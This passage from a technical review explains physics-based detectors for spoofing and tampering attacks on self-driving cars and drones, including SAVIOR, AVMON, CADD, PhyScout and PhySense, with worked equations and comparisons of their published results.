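Jibunoh and colleagues' finding therefore supports physical checks, although it counts against many learned detectors. A physical check only needs the attack's effects to be physically inconsistent, which they can be whether or not the attacker's behaviour is new. *PIA* (2026) applies the same idea to industrial plants. It gives a language model a description of the plant and a recording of normal operation, but no examples of attacks. The model has to work out which physical relations a manipulation would break.

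Physical checks are also less likely to flag rare but harmless events. A detector trained on everyday driving might flag an emergency stop because it is unusual, but a physical check would pass it because the deceleration still matches the brake command. Some conditions can still cause false alarms. On ice, for example, a car may slow much less than the brake command implies, even when there is no attack.

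The idea was slow to reach cars. Ghosh, Zaboli and colleagues found in *A Physics-Informed Context-Aware Approach for Anomaly Detection in Tele-driving Operations* (2024) that detectors for vehicles mostly analysed network messages and made little use of how the vehicle physically behaves. Industrial engineers have used similar comparisons to find broken equipment for more than four decades, according to Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues in *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (2016). The engineers designed these methods for random faults, not for an opponent who knows about the check and tries to evade it.

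### Harm without false motion

The claim that causes are open-ended is hard to dispute. Any one version of a car's software contains a finite number of flaws, but nobody has a complete list of them, and every update changes which flaws are present. Most flaws belong to familiar types, but this helps only a little. An analyst who knows that the next flaw will probably be a memory error still doesn't know which program contains it or what the exploit will look like.

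Some harmful attacks do not change how a car moves. For example, an intruder who uses PerfektBlue to record a conversation does not affect the driving. Among the attack papers that Serag and colleagues reviewed, 33 described ways to obtain information, 28 described ways to falsify it, and 23 described ways to disable something. Physical checks mainly address the second group. These figures count research papers rather than actual attacks, and some of the techniques in the first group came from work on defence.

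A disabled fleet would also pass a physical check. If an attacker prevents a company's taxis from starting, each car receives no command to move and stays still, which is physically consistent. The company would soon notice without the check, but the check would not help it prevent the attack. Other damage could stay hidden longer. For example, switching off the airbags would not change the car's motion, and nobody might find out until a crash.

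An attack can cause a crash without making the car move unusually. Suppose an attacker hides a pedestrian from the car's sensors. The car continues at a steady speed, and its steering, speed and position are consistent with each other. A monitor that checks only the car's motion can't detect that it should have braked. The monitor also has to check the sensor data about the surroundings, and even that would not expose a planner that makes a bad decision from accurate information.

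Whether wrong movements can be measured depends on who controls the measurements. Stuxnet could alter the data that controllers sent back, so operators saw nothing wrong. Urbina and colleagues therefore want researchers to state which parts of a system a detector has to trust. In a related conference paper, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues note that an intruder who falsifies sensor or control signals can also choose how much harm to do, and may stay undetected by following the expected behaviour closely and adding only a little false information at each step.

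Some false readings cannot be detected, however large the error. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) proves that, in systems described by linear equations, a monitor cannot detect an attack if the same measurements could have come from normal operation. Suppose that, from the moment a car starts, an attacker shifts every position reading one metre to the left. The readings are identical to those of a car that really is one metre further left. Speed, steering and rate of turn are all consistent with the shifted positions, so no calculation based on these readings can tell the two cars apart. The monitor needs a separate reference that the attacker has not shifted, such as the lane markings that LD3 uses.

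## SAVIOR, a check on the car's own motion

A monitor that receives a car's speed and steering angle can calculate how fast the car should turn and compare the result with the gyroscope's measurement. In *SAVIOR*, Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020) built a detector around such comparisons and tested it on a drone and a small self-driving car.

SAVIOR uses a set of motion equations that engineers fit to the vehicle before it goes into use. Once the vehicle is moving, the detector uses these equations to predict each sensor's next reading, and it raises an alarm if the real readings keep differing from the predictions.

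The equations describe physical invariants, which Akowuah and Kong define as properties that a physical system always has because its state follows physical laws. SAVIOR assumes a trusted monitor and an attacker who can't falsify everything, so that at least one combination of sensors and commands can still expose the false signal.

### A car treated as a bicycle

For cars, SAVIOR uses a standard simplification called the bicycle model. The two front wheels steer together, so the model replaces them with a single wheel in the middle of the front axle, and it replaces the two rear wheels in the same way. The model needs only two measurements of the car, the distances from its centre of gravity to the front axle (Lf) and to the rear axle (Lr).

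When the front wheel points at an angle δ, the car's centre of gravity moves at a slight angle, β, to the direction in which the car is pointing:

β = arctan( tan δ × Lr ÷ (Lf + Lr) )

At a speed v, the car then turns at this rate:

rate of turn = (v ÷ Lr) × sin β

The model also tracks the car's position. If its heading is ψ, the car moves at v × cos(ψ + β) along one axis of the map and at v × sin(ψ + β) along the other.

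Take a car with both lengths equal to 1.4 metres, travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) with its front wheels at 2 degrees. The tangent of 2 degrees is 0.0349. The centre of gravity is halfway between the axles, so β is about 1 degree, and its sine is 0.01746. The model predicts:

(15 ÷ 1.4) × 0.01746 = 0.187 radians per second

That is almost 11 degrees per second, which takes the car around a circle with a radius of about 80 metres.

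In the masquerade attack described earlier, the driving computer receives a false steering angle of 12 degrees while the wheels are still at 2. At this speed, the model predicts a turn rate of 1.13 radians per second, but the gyroscope measures about 0.19. A real turn at the predicted rate would need a sideways acceleration of 17 metres per second squared, far more than ordinary tyres can provide.

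A drone moves and tilts in three dimensions, so it needs twelve equations instead of these few. Its inputs are the speeds of its four rotors. The rest of the method is the same.

### Fitting the equations to one vehicle

Engineers can find the position of a car's axles with a tape measure. Other quantities are harder to measure directly, such as the thrust that a drone's propellers produce at a given speed. Quinonez and colleagues estimate these from ordinary trips. They record the commands that the vehicle receives and the readings from its sensors, and a program then searches for the values with which the equations best reproduce the recording. "Best" means the smallest total of:

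(calculated reading − recorded reading)²

added up over all the samples.

Fitting can also hide a weakness in the equations. Suppose the gyroscope in the example averages 0.180 radians per second in normal driving at that speed and steering angle, not 0.187. Setting both lengths to 1.45 metres lowers the calculated rate to 0.181, so the program will select those values even though the measured lengths are 1.4. The extra length compensates for the slight sideways slip of the tyres in every bend, which the bicycle model leaves out. At a higher speed the tyres would slip more, and the same correction would be too small.

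SAVIOR predicts the readings with equations that each have a known physical meaning. A neural network could also be trained to predict them, but it might learn motions that no real drone can make, and its alarms would be hard to interpret.

The fitting uses no recordings of attacks, so every attack in the later tests was new to the detector. This is closer to a real zero-day than the test by Amara Korba and colleagues, who withheld one type of attack from a labelled collection. But the SAVIOR team still chose which attacks to try.

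### Predicting the next reading

The detector uses an extended Kalman filter (EKF), which corrects its estimate with new readings many times a second. With the equations alone, small errors in speed and heading would build up until the predictions were useless. Each cycle of the filter has a prediction step and a correction step.

In the prediction step, the filter takes its last estimate of the vehicle's state and the current commands, and calculates where the vehicle should be next. It also works out how uncertain that prediction is:

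new P = F × P × Fᵀ + Q

P is a matrix (a table) of the uncertainties in position, heading and speed. F is a matrix that describes how a small error in the present state would affect the next one, and Fᵀ is F with its rows and columns swapped. For example, at 15 metres per second the car moves 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second. If the estimated heading is wrong by 0.02 radians, or about 1 degree, the predicted position will be 3 centimetres too far to one side. Q adds uncertainty for everything the equations omit.

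The original Kalman filter works with linear equations, in which F can stay the same from one cycle to the next. The bicycle model contains sines and cosines, so the effect of an error depends on the car's heading. The extended filter therefore approximates the curved relation with a straight line and recalculates F in every cycle.

The correction step works as it does in Apollo's localisation software:

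new estimate = prediction + K × (measured − predicted)

As before, the weight K is small when the sensor is noisy.

This correction also lets part of a false reading into the estimate. Suppose K is 0.2 and an attacker suddenly shifts every position reading by 0.5 metres. The first difference between measurement and prediction is 0.5 metres. The filter then moves its estimate 0.1 metres towards the false position, so the next difference is 0.4 metres and the one after that is 0.32. Because the difference shrinks, a sudden attack is easiest to detect when it begins. The rate of turn doesn't have this problem in the bicycle model, because the model predicts it from the speed and steering angle, not from earlier gyroscope readings.

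### Adding up the differences

SAVIOR calculates a residual for each sensor at every sample k:

r(k) = measured − predicted

It adds these up in a CUSUM, as the lane-marking check LD3 does, with a separate sum for each sensor:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − b)

The sum S starts at zero, b is the allowance, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold τ.

The car in the earlier example should be turning at 0.187 radians per second. If an attacker makes its gyroscope report 0.100, the size of the residual is 0.087. With b = 0.02 and τ = 0.5, each sample adds 0.067 to the sum. After seven samples the sum is 0.469, and the eighth raises it to 0.536, which triggers the alarm. At ten samples a second this takes 0.8 seconds, during which the car travels 12 metres.

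A single bad reading has less effect. If a pothole causes a residual of 0.3 for one sample, the sum rises to 0.28. When the residual returns to a normal 0.005, the sum falls by 0.015 per sample and reaches zero in about two seconds. The false steering report of 12 degrees, however, produces a residual of about 0.95 and triggers the alarm at the first sample.

In that last case the alarm would be on the gyroscope's sum, although the gyroscope is working and the steering report is false.

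### What SAVIOR improved on

Before SAVIOR, Choi, Lee and colleagues built a detector for drones and ground rovers, described in *Detecting attacks against robotic vehicles* (2018). They derived its equations by modelling the vehicle's physical properties together with its control program. The detector differed from SAVIOR in two ways.

The first was that its equations were linear. A linear model can describe a car driving straight ahead quite well. But if a car travelling at 15 metres per second turns 30 degrees, it advances only 13 metres along its original line in the next second, and a model that still predicts 15 will be wrong by 2 metres. A drone has the same problem constantly because it keeps tilting and turning. When Quinonez and colleagues sent a drone to three points in succession, the linear model's predictions had clearly larger errors than the EKF's.

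SAVIOR also added up its errors differently. Choi and colleagues averaged the squared residuals over a time window and then started again from zero. Suppose that poor predictions force the engineers to set the alarm at an average of 0.01. The false gyroscope reading gives a residual of 0.087, whose square is about 0.0076, so the average stays below 0.01 however long the attack lasts. SAVIOR's CUSUM has no window, so any residual that stays above the allowance will eventually trigger it.

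SAVIOR replaced the equations and the averaging at the same time, so its detection results can't show how much of the improvement came from better predictions and how much from CUSUM.

### The tests on a drone and a small car

The drone was an Intel Aero, which the team also studied in a simulator, and the car was a scale-model rally car that used a camera to follow a line. In the car test, a malicious program overwrote the real camera images by publishing false ones at a faster rate. The false images made the line appear 0.5 metres from its true position, so the car steered to correct a nonexistent error and drifted away from the line. SAVIOR raised an alarm after 0.1 seconds.

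That result is less impressive than it may appear, because the car's software could report a distance of at most 0.2 metres from the line, and a false shift of 0.5 metres pushed the reading to that limit. A much smaller shift would have been a harder test.

The drone tests compared SAVIOR with the linear method over a range of alarm thresholds. SAVIOR detected nearly all attacks that added a constant error to the gyroscope, with a false-positive rate below 2%. The linear method could detect nearly all of them only with a false-positive rate of about 40%. SAVIOR was also faster at fixed thresholds, and it did better than the linear method on the car.

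A 2% false-alarm rate would still be far too high for a taxi if it applied to every check. At ten checks a second, the car would raise a false alarm about every five seconds. Engineers could raise the threshold, but they would then detect some attacks later or not at all.

The researchers made all the attacks in software, by replacing a reading before it reached the vehicle's controller. This is a reasonable way to imitate malicious code inside a car, since the detector compares numbers, but it imitates a laser or a sound wave less well. A real laser or sound wave might produce noisier readings than the attacker intended, which would help the detector, or it might disturb several sensors at once, which could make the attack harder to detect.

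The detector used only about 5.4% of the drone's processor time and 2.3% of the car's, and the car version added only 231 lines of code. On the drone, the check ran just before each command went to the motors, so that a later version could block the command.

### False alarms in the wind

SAVIOR's equations for the drone assume still air. There was little wind when the team flew the real drone, so they simulated gusts with a model that the US Department of Defense accepts for aircraft design. The controller changed the rotor speeds to resist the wind. The EKF predicted the drone's motion from those changes without accounting for the wind, so its predictions were wrong and the detector raised false alarms.

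The team then gave the simulated drone a wind sensor and added the wind's force to the equations, which may prevent such alarms. But the wind sensor is one more instrument that an attacker can try to spoof.

Cars are heavier and stay on the ground, but they meet disturbances of their own, and tyres may be the most important source. Suppose that on a long motorway exit, tyre slip makes the example car turn 15% more slowly than the bicycle model predicts. The residual is then about 0.028, which exceeds the allowance of 0.02 by 0.008. After a little more than six seconds in the bend, the sum passes 0.5 and the alarm sounds, even though there is no attack.

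An allowance of 0.03 would prevent that alarm and delay the detection of the false gyroscope reading by only one sample, but errors smaller than 0.03 would then never add up. The usual allowance for a drone or a model car may be quite wrong for a full-size car, which has different tyres and drives much faster. This probably helps explain why SAVIOR did little better than guessing in the lane-marking study's tests on recordings from full-size cars.

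### AVMON

Better predictions would allow a lower threshold without more false alarms. In *AVMON*, Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the predictions by adding to SAVIOR's approach.

AVMON first tunes the EKF's uncertainty settings with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and varies the best settings found so far. Engineers often choose these settings by hand, and bad choices make the filter give its sensors too much or too little weight. AVMON then trains a small neural network to predict the tuned filter's remaining error, and subtracts that prediction from the residual. The network can learn, for example, that the filter tends to be wrong in the same way in every sharp turn.

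The team measured how far the predicted position was from the true one on a closed loop and on a straight track.

| Prediction method | Loop, average error | Loop, largest error | Straight, average error | Straight, largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EKF | 1.77 m | 8.92 m | 0.08 m | 0.16 m |
| Tuned EKF | 1.06 m | 6.46 m | 0.04 m | 0.08 m |
| Tuned EKF and neural network | 0.16 m | 0.49 m | 0.03 m | 0.05 m |

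On the straight track, the plain EKF was accurate enough. On the loop, its largest error was almost 9 metres, and a detector can't treat a difference of 1 metre as suspicious if its predictions are often off by more than that. In a test with false GPS positions on a ground vehicle, SAVIOR detected only shifts of more than 5 metres, while AVMON also detected shifts of less than 1 metre. Shifts of about 1 metre matter on the road because an error of 0.9 metres can put a car off a local street.

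AVMON also replaced CUSUM with a method that gives recent residuals more weight than old ones. Across the team's drone flights, which included sharp turns and mid-air stops, AVMON detected attacks 0.6 seconds earlier than SAVIOR on average. It raised fewer false alarms in simulated wind and rain because the network had learned some weather effects that the equations leave out.

Abdo and colleagues report that AVMON detected nearly all attacks on a drone with under 1% false positives, and say that SAVIOR would need a false-positive rate above 30% to detect as many. SAVIOR's developers had reported a rate below 2%. Both figures for SAVIOR may be correct, because Abdo's team flew more difficult routes. SAVIOR beat the linear method by a wide margin in one team's tests and lost to AVMON by a similar margin in another's. A detector's false-positive rate depends so much on the route and the attack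 that rates from different papers are hard to compare.

The neural network also reintroduces a problem that SAVIOR's designers wanted to avoid. Its corrections are reliable only in conditions like those in its training data, as Abdo and colleagues acknowledge. In other conditions, it could add an error instead of removing one. Its inputs also include the readings being checked, so a false reading might in principle distort the correction meant to help expose it.

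AVMON still runs quickly enough for use in a vehicle. It took about 4 milliseconds out of every 100 on the team's ground vehicle, a radio-controlled car with a Raspberry Pi, which is a cheap single-board computer. The team also used a driving simulator and a drone controller connected to simulated flights, but no full-size car.

### A check built for production cars

Chen and Shin of the University of Michigan and Dadras of Ford based *Context-Aware Anomaly Detection Using Vehicle Dynamics* (2024) on the data that real cars make available. They point out that many earlier detectors need measurements such as the turning force at each wheel, which production cars usually do not send over their internal networks. Researchers who build their own model car can record whatever they like, but a company adding a detector to an existing car has only the pedal positions, gear, engine torque, speed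 and a few other measurements.

A car's response to the accelerator also depends on things the car may not measure. Half throttle produces less acceleration uphill than on a level road, and less with five passengers than with one. Without data on the slope, the detector may wrongly flag the slow response as an attack.

Chen and colleagues' detector, CADD, estimates the road's slope in several ways and checks whether the estimates agree. Suppose a certain throttle position normally gives an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, but the car accelerates at only 0.5. A slope of θ reduces acceleration by 9.81 × sin θ, so an uphill slope of about 2.9 degrees would explain the difference. CADD can then compare this with the slope calculated from changes in GPS altitude. If the altitude is rising, nothing is wrong, but if it is constant, the engine, the acceleration reading or the altitude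 reading is probably at fault. CADD also allows for tyre slip and the car's total mass.

This differs from SAVIOR, which predicts a reading and compares it with the real one. CADD calculates something that nobody has measured, from separate groups of data, and does not have to assume in advance that any particular group is honest. When an attacker manipulated the acceleration by 0.2 g, it identified the affected group correctly in 92% of cases. (One g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared.)

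The team tested CADD on data recorded directly from the CAN bus during real driving by three people. They also tested it in CarSim, a simulator that carmakers use, where they could give CADD better slope data and make the road slippery without endangering anyone. They added the false data themselves in both tests.

| | Real recordings | Simulation, without tyre slip |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in slope needed for an alarm | 14° | 2° |
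| Equivalent change in acceleration | 0.24 g | 0.035 g |
| Size of the manipulation | 0.3 g | 0.07 g |
| Manipulated samples flagged | over 80% | 97% |
| False positives | about 6% | 4.5% |
| Average delay before detection | 1.6 s | 0.8 s |

The 14-degree threshold on real recordings comes from the GPS altitude, which updated once a second and changed in steps of about 3 metres. At 45 kilometres per hour the car covers 12.5 metres in a second, so a single step looks like a 14-degree hill. CADD can't respond to anything smaller without flagging rounding errors as attacks, so it worked reliably only against manipulations of around 3 metres per second squared, roughly half the deceleration of hard braking. At 0.05 g it took 18 seconds on average to respond.

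Better slope data removed most of that problem in the simulator. Even on a very slippery road, where the tyres slipped for up to a third of the trip, CADD flagged 92% of samples manipulated by 0.07 g, with under 7% false positives.

Chen and colleagues report more than 96% detection and less than 0.5% false positives over 87,000 test cases. The basic detector's 6% false positive rate on real recordings is a better guide to how it performed when it judged each sample separately. At ten samples a second, that rate would produce a false flag every second or two, so a car could not brake each time. The team suggests using CADD to warn owners that their car needs inspection, not as a real-time defence.

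They also compared it with two earlier detectors, EVAD and PID-Piper, using the same limited data. When set to keep false positives low, each took more than 7 seconds to detect a 0.3 g manipulation in the real recordings. This shows how they might perform in a production car, but it is a harsh test of their designs because neither had all the measurements it was built to use.

Tests on recordings also can't show how a car's response to an attack would affect detection. The researchers changed the data after the trip, so the car never responded to it. A self-driving car that received a false acceleration reading might accelerate harder, and this change in its real motion could make the attack easier or harder to detect.

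### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

*ATHENA* looks for physical relations without information about what the messages mean. Carmakers usually keep the layout of their CAN messages secret, so an outsider may not know which bytes contain the wheel speed. ATHENA searches recordings of normal driving for messages whose contents tend to change together, and turns the most reliable patterns into rules. When a car brakes, for example, the bytes for several related quantities should all change in a particular way.

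A remote server does the computationally heavy search for rules and sends them to the car, where a small computer only has to check whether they hold. ATHENA's developers tested it on ROAD, a collection of CAN data from a real car, and report that it detected complex attacks much better than earlier methods. Its rules are less certain than the bicycle model, because two values that always changed together in the recordings may do so because of physics or only because nobody drove the car in a way that would separate them.

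Ghosh and colleagues studied false steering commands in cars that a person drives remotely. They added errors to the steering commands in recordings of real turns and built two checks to detect the errors. One learns how the vehicle normally responds in left turns, right turns and U-turns, and the other compares each manoeuvre with the planned route.

The second check covers a case that SAVIOR would miss, in which the car correctly carries out a forged command, as the Jeep did. For example, a forged right turn is suspicious only because the delivery route goes straight. The results are preliminary, and the method assumes that the vehicle's physical parameters are known and the planned route is accurate.

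Several recent detectors address GPS attacks that build up slowly. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) compares a single false jump of 10 metres with ten steps of 1 metre in the same direction. Both produce the same final error, but a detector that checks each step separately may accept all ten.

*High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) compares the distance between successive positions from satellite navigation with the distance implied by the car's motion sensors. It divides the difference by the expected uncertainty, so a difference of 0.3 metres counts for much more when the usual error is 0.1 metres than when it is 1 metre. A neural network then tracks how the differences develop and persist, and the system confirms an alarm only if the evidence lasts.

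*High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a closely related detector that also tracks how fast the residual is growing and whether that growth is speeding up. If the residual rises from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3 metres, the trend may reveal an attack before any single value looks alarming. In tests, the detector detected both labelled changes from normal driving to an attack within four samples, but two changes are too few to establish how often it would succeed.

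In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) combined a mathematical model of a vehicle with machine learning to describe its normal behaviour. They tested their defences on the QCar, a small research vehicle, by blinding its depth camera and tampering with its perception software. They used a separate check on the software files to find the tampering. A model of the car's motion could not detect an altered program that had not yet changed how the car moved.

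*Securing Platooning Vehicles*, by SAVIOR's first author, Quinonez, with Safaoui and colleagues, extends the comparison beyond a vehicle's own equations of motion. Its framework, Shared Reality, checks whether different sensors detect the same physical surroundings. This can reveal a false camera image that conflicts with the other sensors' data, even if the car's response to the image is consistent with the bicycle model.

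## PhyScout and PhySense, checks on the surrounding scene

SAVIOR would not raise an alarm if a self-driving car braked for a ghost vehicle or drove past a misread stop sign, because in both cases the car moves as commanded. To detect either attack, a monitor has to check the car's description of its surroundings.

The car's surroundings also obey physical laws. Solid objects don't suddenly vanish or turn into something else, and they move along continuous paths. When the car moves, each stationary object must shift in the camera image by an amount that depends on the car's motion and the object's distance. *Securing Autonomous Vehicles with Robust Physical Invariants*, which develops SAVIOR further, describes a slow attack that SAVIOR cannot detect but that the Shared Reality check can help expose.

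Two detectors presented at the same conference in October 2024 check for physical consistency. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) follows points in the camera image and tests whether they move as geometry requires. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an object's label fits its size, surface and behaviour.

### Five kinds of conflict

Xu and colleagues observed that a human driver would notice most spoofing immediately, because the view through the windscreen would contradict it. They then sorted published attacks by goal and defined five kinds of conflict between a false reading and the real scene.

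| Conflict | Example | Sign of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Global space tearing | A false GPS signal puts the car on another street | The position jumps, but the camera's view changes smoothly |
| Global space shifting | A false signal moves the position slightly to one side | The view does not shift with the position |
| Target entity confusion | A ghost vehicle appears, or a real one disappears from the car's list of objects | The ghost's image points move wrongly, or the missing vehicle's points are still there |
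| Target semantic confusion | The software relabels a car as a bird | The label changes, but the points do not |
| Target flickering | An attack works in some frames and fails in others | The object or its label comes and goes |

PhyScout has no separate test for flickering. It uses flickering to help detect hidden and mislabelled objects.

### From image points to a test value

PhyScout first looks for points that it can find again in the next image. It compares each pixel with 16 others on a small circle around it, and if 12 in a row are clearly brighter or darker than that pixel, it keeps the pixel as a feature point. Most feature points lie on corners and edges. PhyScout describes each one with 256 ones and zeros, based on comparisons of brightness around it, and matches points between images whose descriptions differ in the fewest digits. This method, called ORB, runs without a graphics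 processor.

The next step is triangulation, which calculates a point's distance from its shift between two images taken at different places. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point's horizontal position, measured from the centre of the image, is:

image position = 1,000 × distance to the side ÷ distance ahead

Suppose the corner of a road sign appears 100 pixels to the right of the image centre. The car drives 5 metres straight ahead, and the corner is now at 120 pixels. If the corner was Z metres ahead at first, then 100 × Z = 120 × (Z − 5), so Z is 30. The corner was 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right.

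PhyScout can now predict where the corner will appear next, a step known as reprojection. After the car moves one more metre forward, the sign is 24 metres ahead, so the corner should be at 125 pixels. Suppose a false GPS signal indicates that the car has also moved half a metre to the left. From there the sign would be 3.5 metres to the right and its corner would appear at about 146 pixels, but the camera still shows it at 125.

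| Point | Distance ahead | Position in the image | Position predicted from the false GPS reading | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 24 m | 125.0 | 145.8 | 20.8 |
| Kerb | 12 m | 166.7 | 208.3 | 41.7 |
| Building on the left | 48 m | −125.0 | −114.6 | 10.4 |

The mean mismatch is 24.3 pixels, far more than ordinary measurement noise would cause. PhyScout's actual calculation squares the mismatches, weights them by the expected noise and uses an optimiser to search for the best fit before taking the mean, so its thresholds are not simple pixel distances.

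The check works best with nearby points. The same half-metre error would shift a point 200 metres away by only 2.5 pixels, so the check is less sensitive on an open plain, where fewer points are close, than in a street.

A ghost vehicle has a false distance rather than a false position. Suppose the ghost appears to be 10 metres ahead, but the image points at that spot belong to a wall 50 metres away. If the car drives one metre forward, a point 100 pixels from the image centre should move out to 111 pixels if it is on the ghost. Because the point is on the wall, it moves only to 102.

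For a hidden object, PhyScout raises an alarm when the mismatch is small rather than large. It uses the object's last known speed relative to the car to predict where the object should be, then looks for its feature points there. If the points match, the object is still on the road and the car's software has lost it. PhyScout also raises an alarm when an object's label changes but its points still match.

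Both tests need an earlier, correct detection for comparison, so they would miss an attack that succeeded from the moment the object came into view and never failed. Xu and colleagues expect such attacks to be rare, because stickers and projected patterns that fool a recognition network tend to work only at certain distances and angles.

### How PhyScout performed

The team ran PhyScout alongside Baidu's Apollo 7.0 in the driving simulator CARLA and replaced data inside Apollo to imitate successful attacks.

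| Simulated attack | Result | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Position jumps for ten frames | Jump of 60, threshold 20 | 75.3 ms |
| Position drifts sideways by 0.2 m per frame | Mismatch of 132, threshold 40 | 72.1 ms |
| Ghost obstacle | Mismatch rises above the threshold of 10 | 55.4 ms |
| Vehicle ahead hidden | Mismatch stays far below 10 | 58.2 ms |
| Vehicle ahead relabelled as a bird | Mismatch stays far below 10 | 56.5 ms |

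Xu and colleagues conclude that PhyScout detects all these attacks, but they show only one example run of each and give no detection rates for the simulator. They had also run each attack in five scenes and set the thresholds between the normal and attacked values. The examples therefore show a gap between those values, but not how often an ordinary drive would cross a threshold.

The PhyScout paper gives rates for a physical test in which a small robot with a camera drove indoors at 1 metre per second towards printed stop signs. Some of the signs carried a pattern that hid them from the recognition software. PhyScout detected every attack, at three viewing angles, in 76 to 81 milliseconds, and raised no false alarms. Each run began 5 metres from the sign and lasted about five seconds, so twenty trials amount to a few minutes of driving at most, with no traffic, rain or oncoming headlights.

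PhyScout took at most about 75 milliseconds to find a false detection and another 10 to alert the control software, whereas Apollo took 208 milliseconds to turn the false detection into a command. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 1.5 metres in 75 milliseconds. PhyScout used about 8% of a powerful desktop processor's capacity while the simulated car was moving. Finding the feature points took at least 90% of the detection time, so that step would have to be made faster for a slower computer in a car.

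The team used recorded drives from the public KITTI dataset only to test whether altering the image could disrupt the check. In one scene, more than 62% of the feature points had to move before the calculated position went wrong, and small printed patterns hardly affected the error. These tests concerned attempts to increase the mismatch, so they do not show how PhyScout would perform against an attacker who tried to keep it small.

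### How PhySense judges a label

PhyScout detects when a label changes without reason, but it doesn't determine what the object actually is. PhySense is meant to do both. Yu and colleagues designed it for attacks that alter an object's appearance, such as a printed patch on the back of a car that makes a recognition network label it a pedestrian. The patch doesn't change the car's length or the way it turns, and the driver behind still keeps a distance from it.

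PhySense uses the camera images to estimate a three-dimensional box around each object and calculates the object's velocity and acceleration from successive boxes. It then collects four kinds of evidence.

The first is size. Suppose a labelled dataset contains 200 objects between 1.6 and 1.8 metres tall, 150 pedestrians and 50 cars. An object of that height then has a 75% probability of being a pedestrian. PhySense does the same for length and width, and a length of 4 metres practically rules out a pedestrian.

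PhySense checks texture by sampling eight small regions of the surface, recording how each pixel's brightness compares with its neighbours', and passing the result to a set of decision trees. Metal and cloth produce different patterns, and a patch rarely covers all eight regions. A neural network trained on 13,857 hand-labelled examples recognises behaviour, such as turning left, and simple rules then discard any behaviour that contradicts the measured motion. Lastly, PhySense looks for interactions between objects that are about to reach the same point at the same time, since they will probably react to each other. It distinguishes 25 types of reaction, such as a vehicle yielding to a cyclist.

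PhySense combines the evidence in a graph called a conditional random field, in which each object is a node and each interaction is a link. With made-up scores, the evidence for the car with the patch might look like this:

| Evidence | Pedestrian | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Texture | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Behaviour | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Interactions | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.67 | 2.75 |

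The patch has misled the texture analysis, but the other evidence outweighs it, and PhySense chooses "car". Because the recognition network's label is "pedestrian", PhySense raises an alarm and proposes "car" as the correction. In a real scene, the score for an interaction depends on the labels of both objects, so PhySense looks for the combination of labels with the highest total score for the whole scene. It learns from data how much weight to give behaviour and interactions for each type of object.

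### Over 99% detection

Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on two public collections of recorded drives, nuScenes and KITTI, and on videos from CARLA. They added patches to the images digitally and kept only the cases in which the network had been right before the attack and wrong after it. These are the results for large patches:

| Data | Wrong labels detected | Labels corrected | False positives |
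|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 99.7% | 98.3% | 5.1% |
| KITTI | 100% | 99.99% | 0% |
| CARLA | 99.9% | 98.9% | 5.1% |

Smaller patches made little difference. All four kinds of evidence mattered, size most of all. Removing size lowered the correction rate to 70%, while removing any one of the others left it between 83% and 89%.

A false positive here is an object that the network labelled correctly but PhySense did not, and a 5% rate means one in every 20 objects. Most of the errors involved cars and trucks, which are often similar in size and behave alike. Yu and colleagues point out that a self-driving car would treat the two in much the same way. A system could ignore disagreements over whether an object is a car or a truck. The paper also gives a rate of 5.4% for wrong labels that PhySense failed to correct in nuScenes, which is hard to reconcile with a correction rate of 98.3%.

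The team then drove a 2023 Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours through car parks, residential areas and main roads. Other vehicles carried the patterns on paper or on a screen, or had them projected onto the bodywork. The researchers copied the Tesla's video recordings from a USB drive and analysed them with PhySense. PhySense did not control the car, and the test does not show whether the patterns would have fooled Tesla's own software. Correction was slightly less reliable than on the public data, mainly because passing traffic sometimes blocked the view. The analysis took 39 milliseconds on average, on hardware that included a powerful graphics card.

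Attackers who knew how PhySense worked had limited success. With the best of three strategies, 12% of their patterns fooled it at least once.

PhySense improved on PercepGuard, an earlier detector that checks whether an object's label fits its track. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, introduced PercepGuard. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, it detected 95.9% of the wrong labels but corrected only 72.7%, with 23% false positives. Flickering caused some of these errors. When an attack made a cyclist disappear for a few frames, the track seemed to jump, and PercepGuard treated the apparent speed as evidence of a motor vehicle.

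### Later checks on labels

PhySense, like SAVIOR, did worse in a rival team's tests. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) reports that PhySense corrected 86.5% of wrong labels on nuScenes, whereas Yu and colleagues had measured 98%. The later team used a newer recognition network and its own versions of the attacks. With the smallest projected patterns, the rate fell to 73%.

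The 2026 detector predicts each object's type twice, once from its appearance and once from its motion, and measures how far the two predictions differ. If p and q are the two probabilities for a type of object, the measure is the sum over all types of:

(p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

Suppose an object's appearance gives a 90% probability that it is a pedestrian and 10% that it is a car, while its motion gives the reverse. The sum is 3.5, above the alarm threshold of 0.2. If the motion instead gives an 85% probability of a pedestrian, the sum is 0.02. When the sum exceeds the threshold, the detector uses the label based on motion.

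It also uses small, rapid jumps in an object's estimated position. Many systems smooth these out as noise, but attacks on an object's appearance tend to make them larger. The detector corrected 92.1% of the labels on nuScenes and took 19 milliseconds, compared with 42 for PhySense. Attackers with full knowledge of the detector reduced the correction rate to 72.4%. The method depends on reliable tracking, and sharp braking by another driver can briefly push the measure over the threshold.

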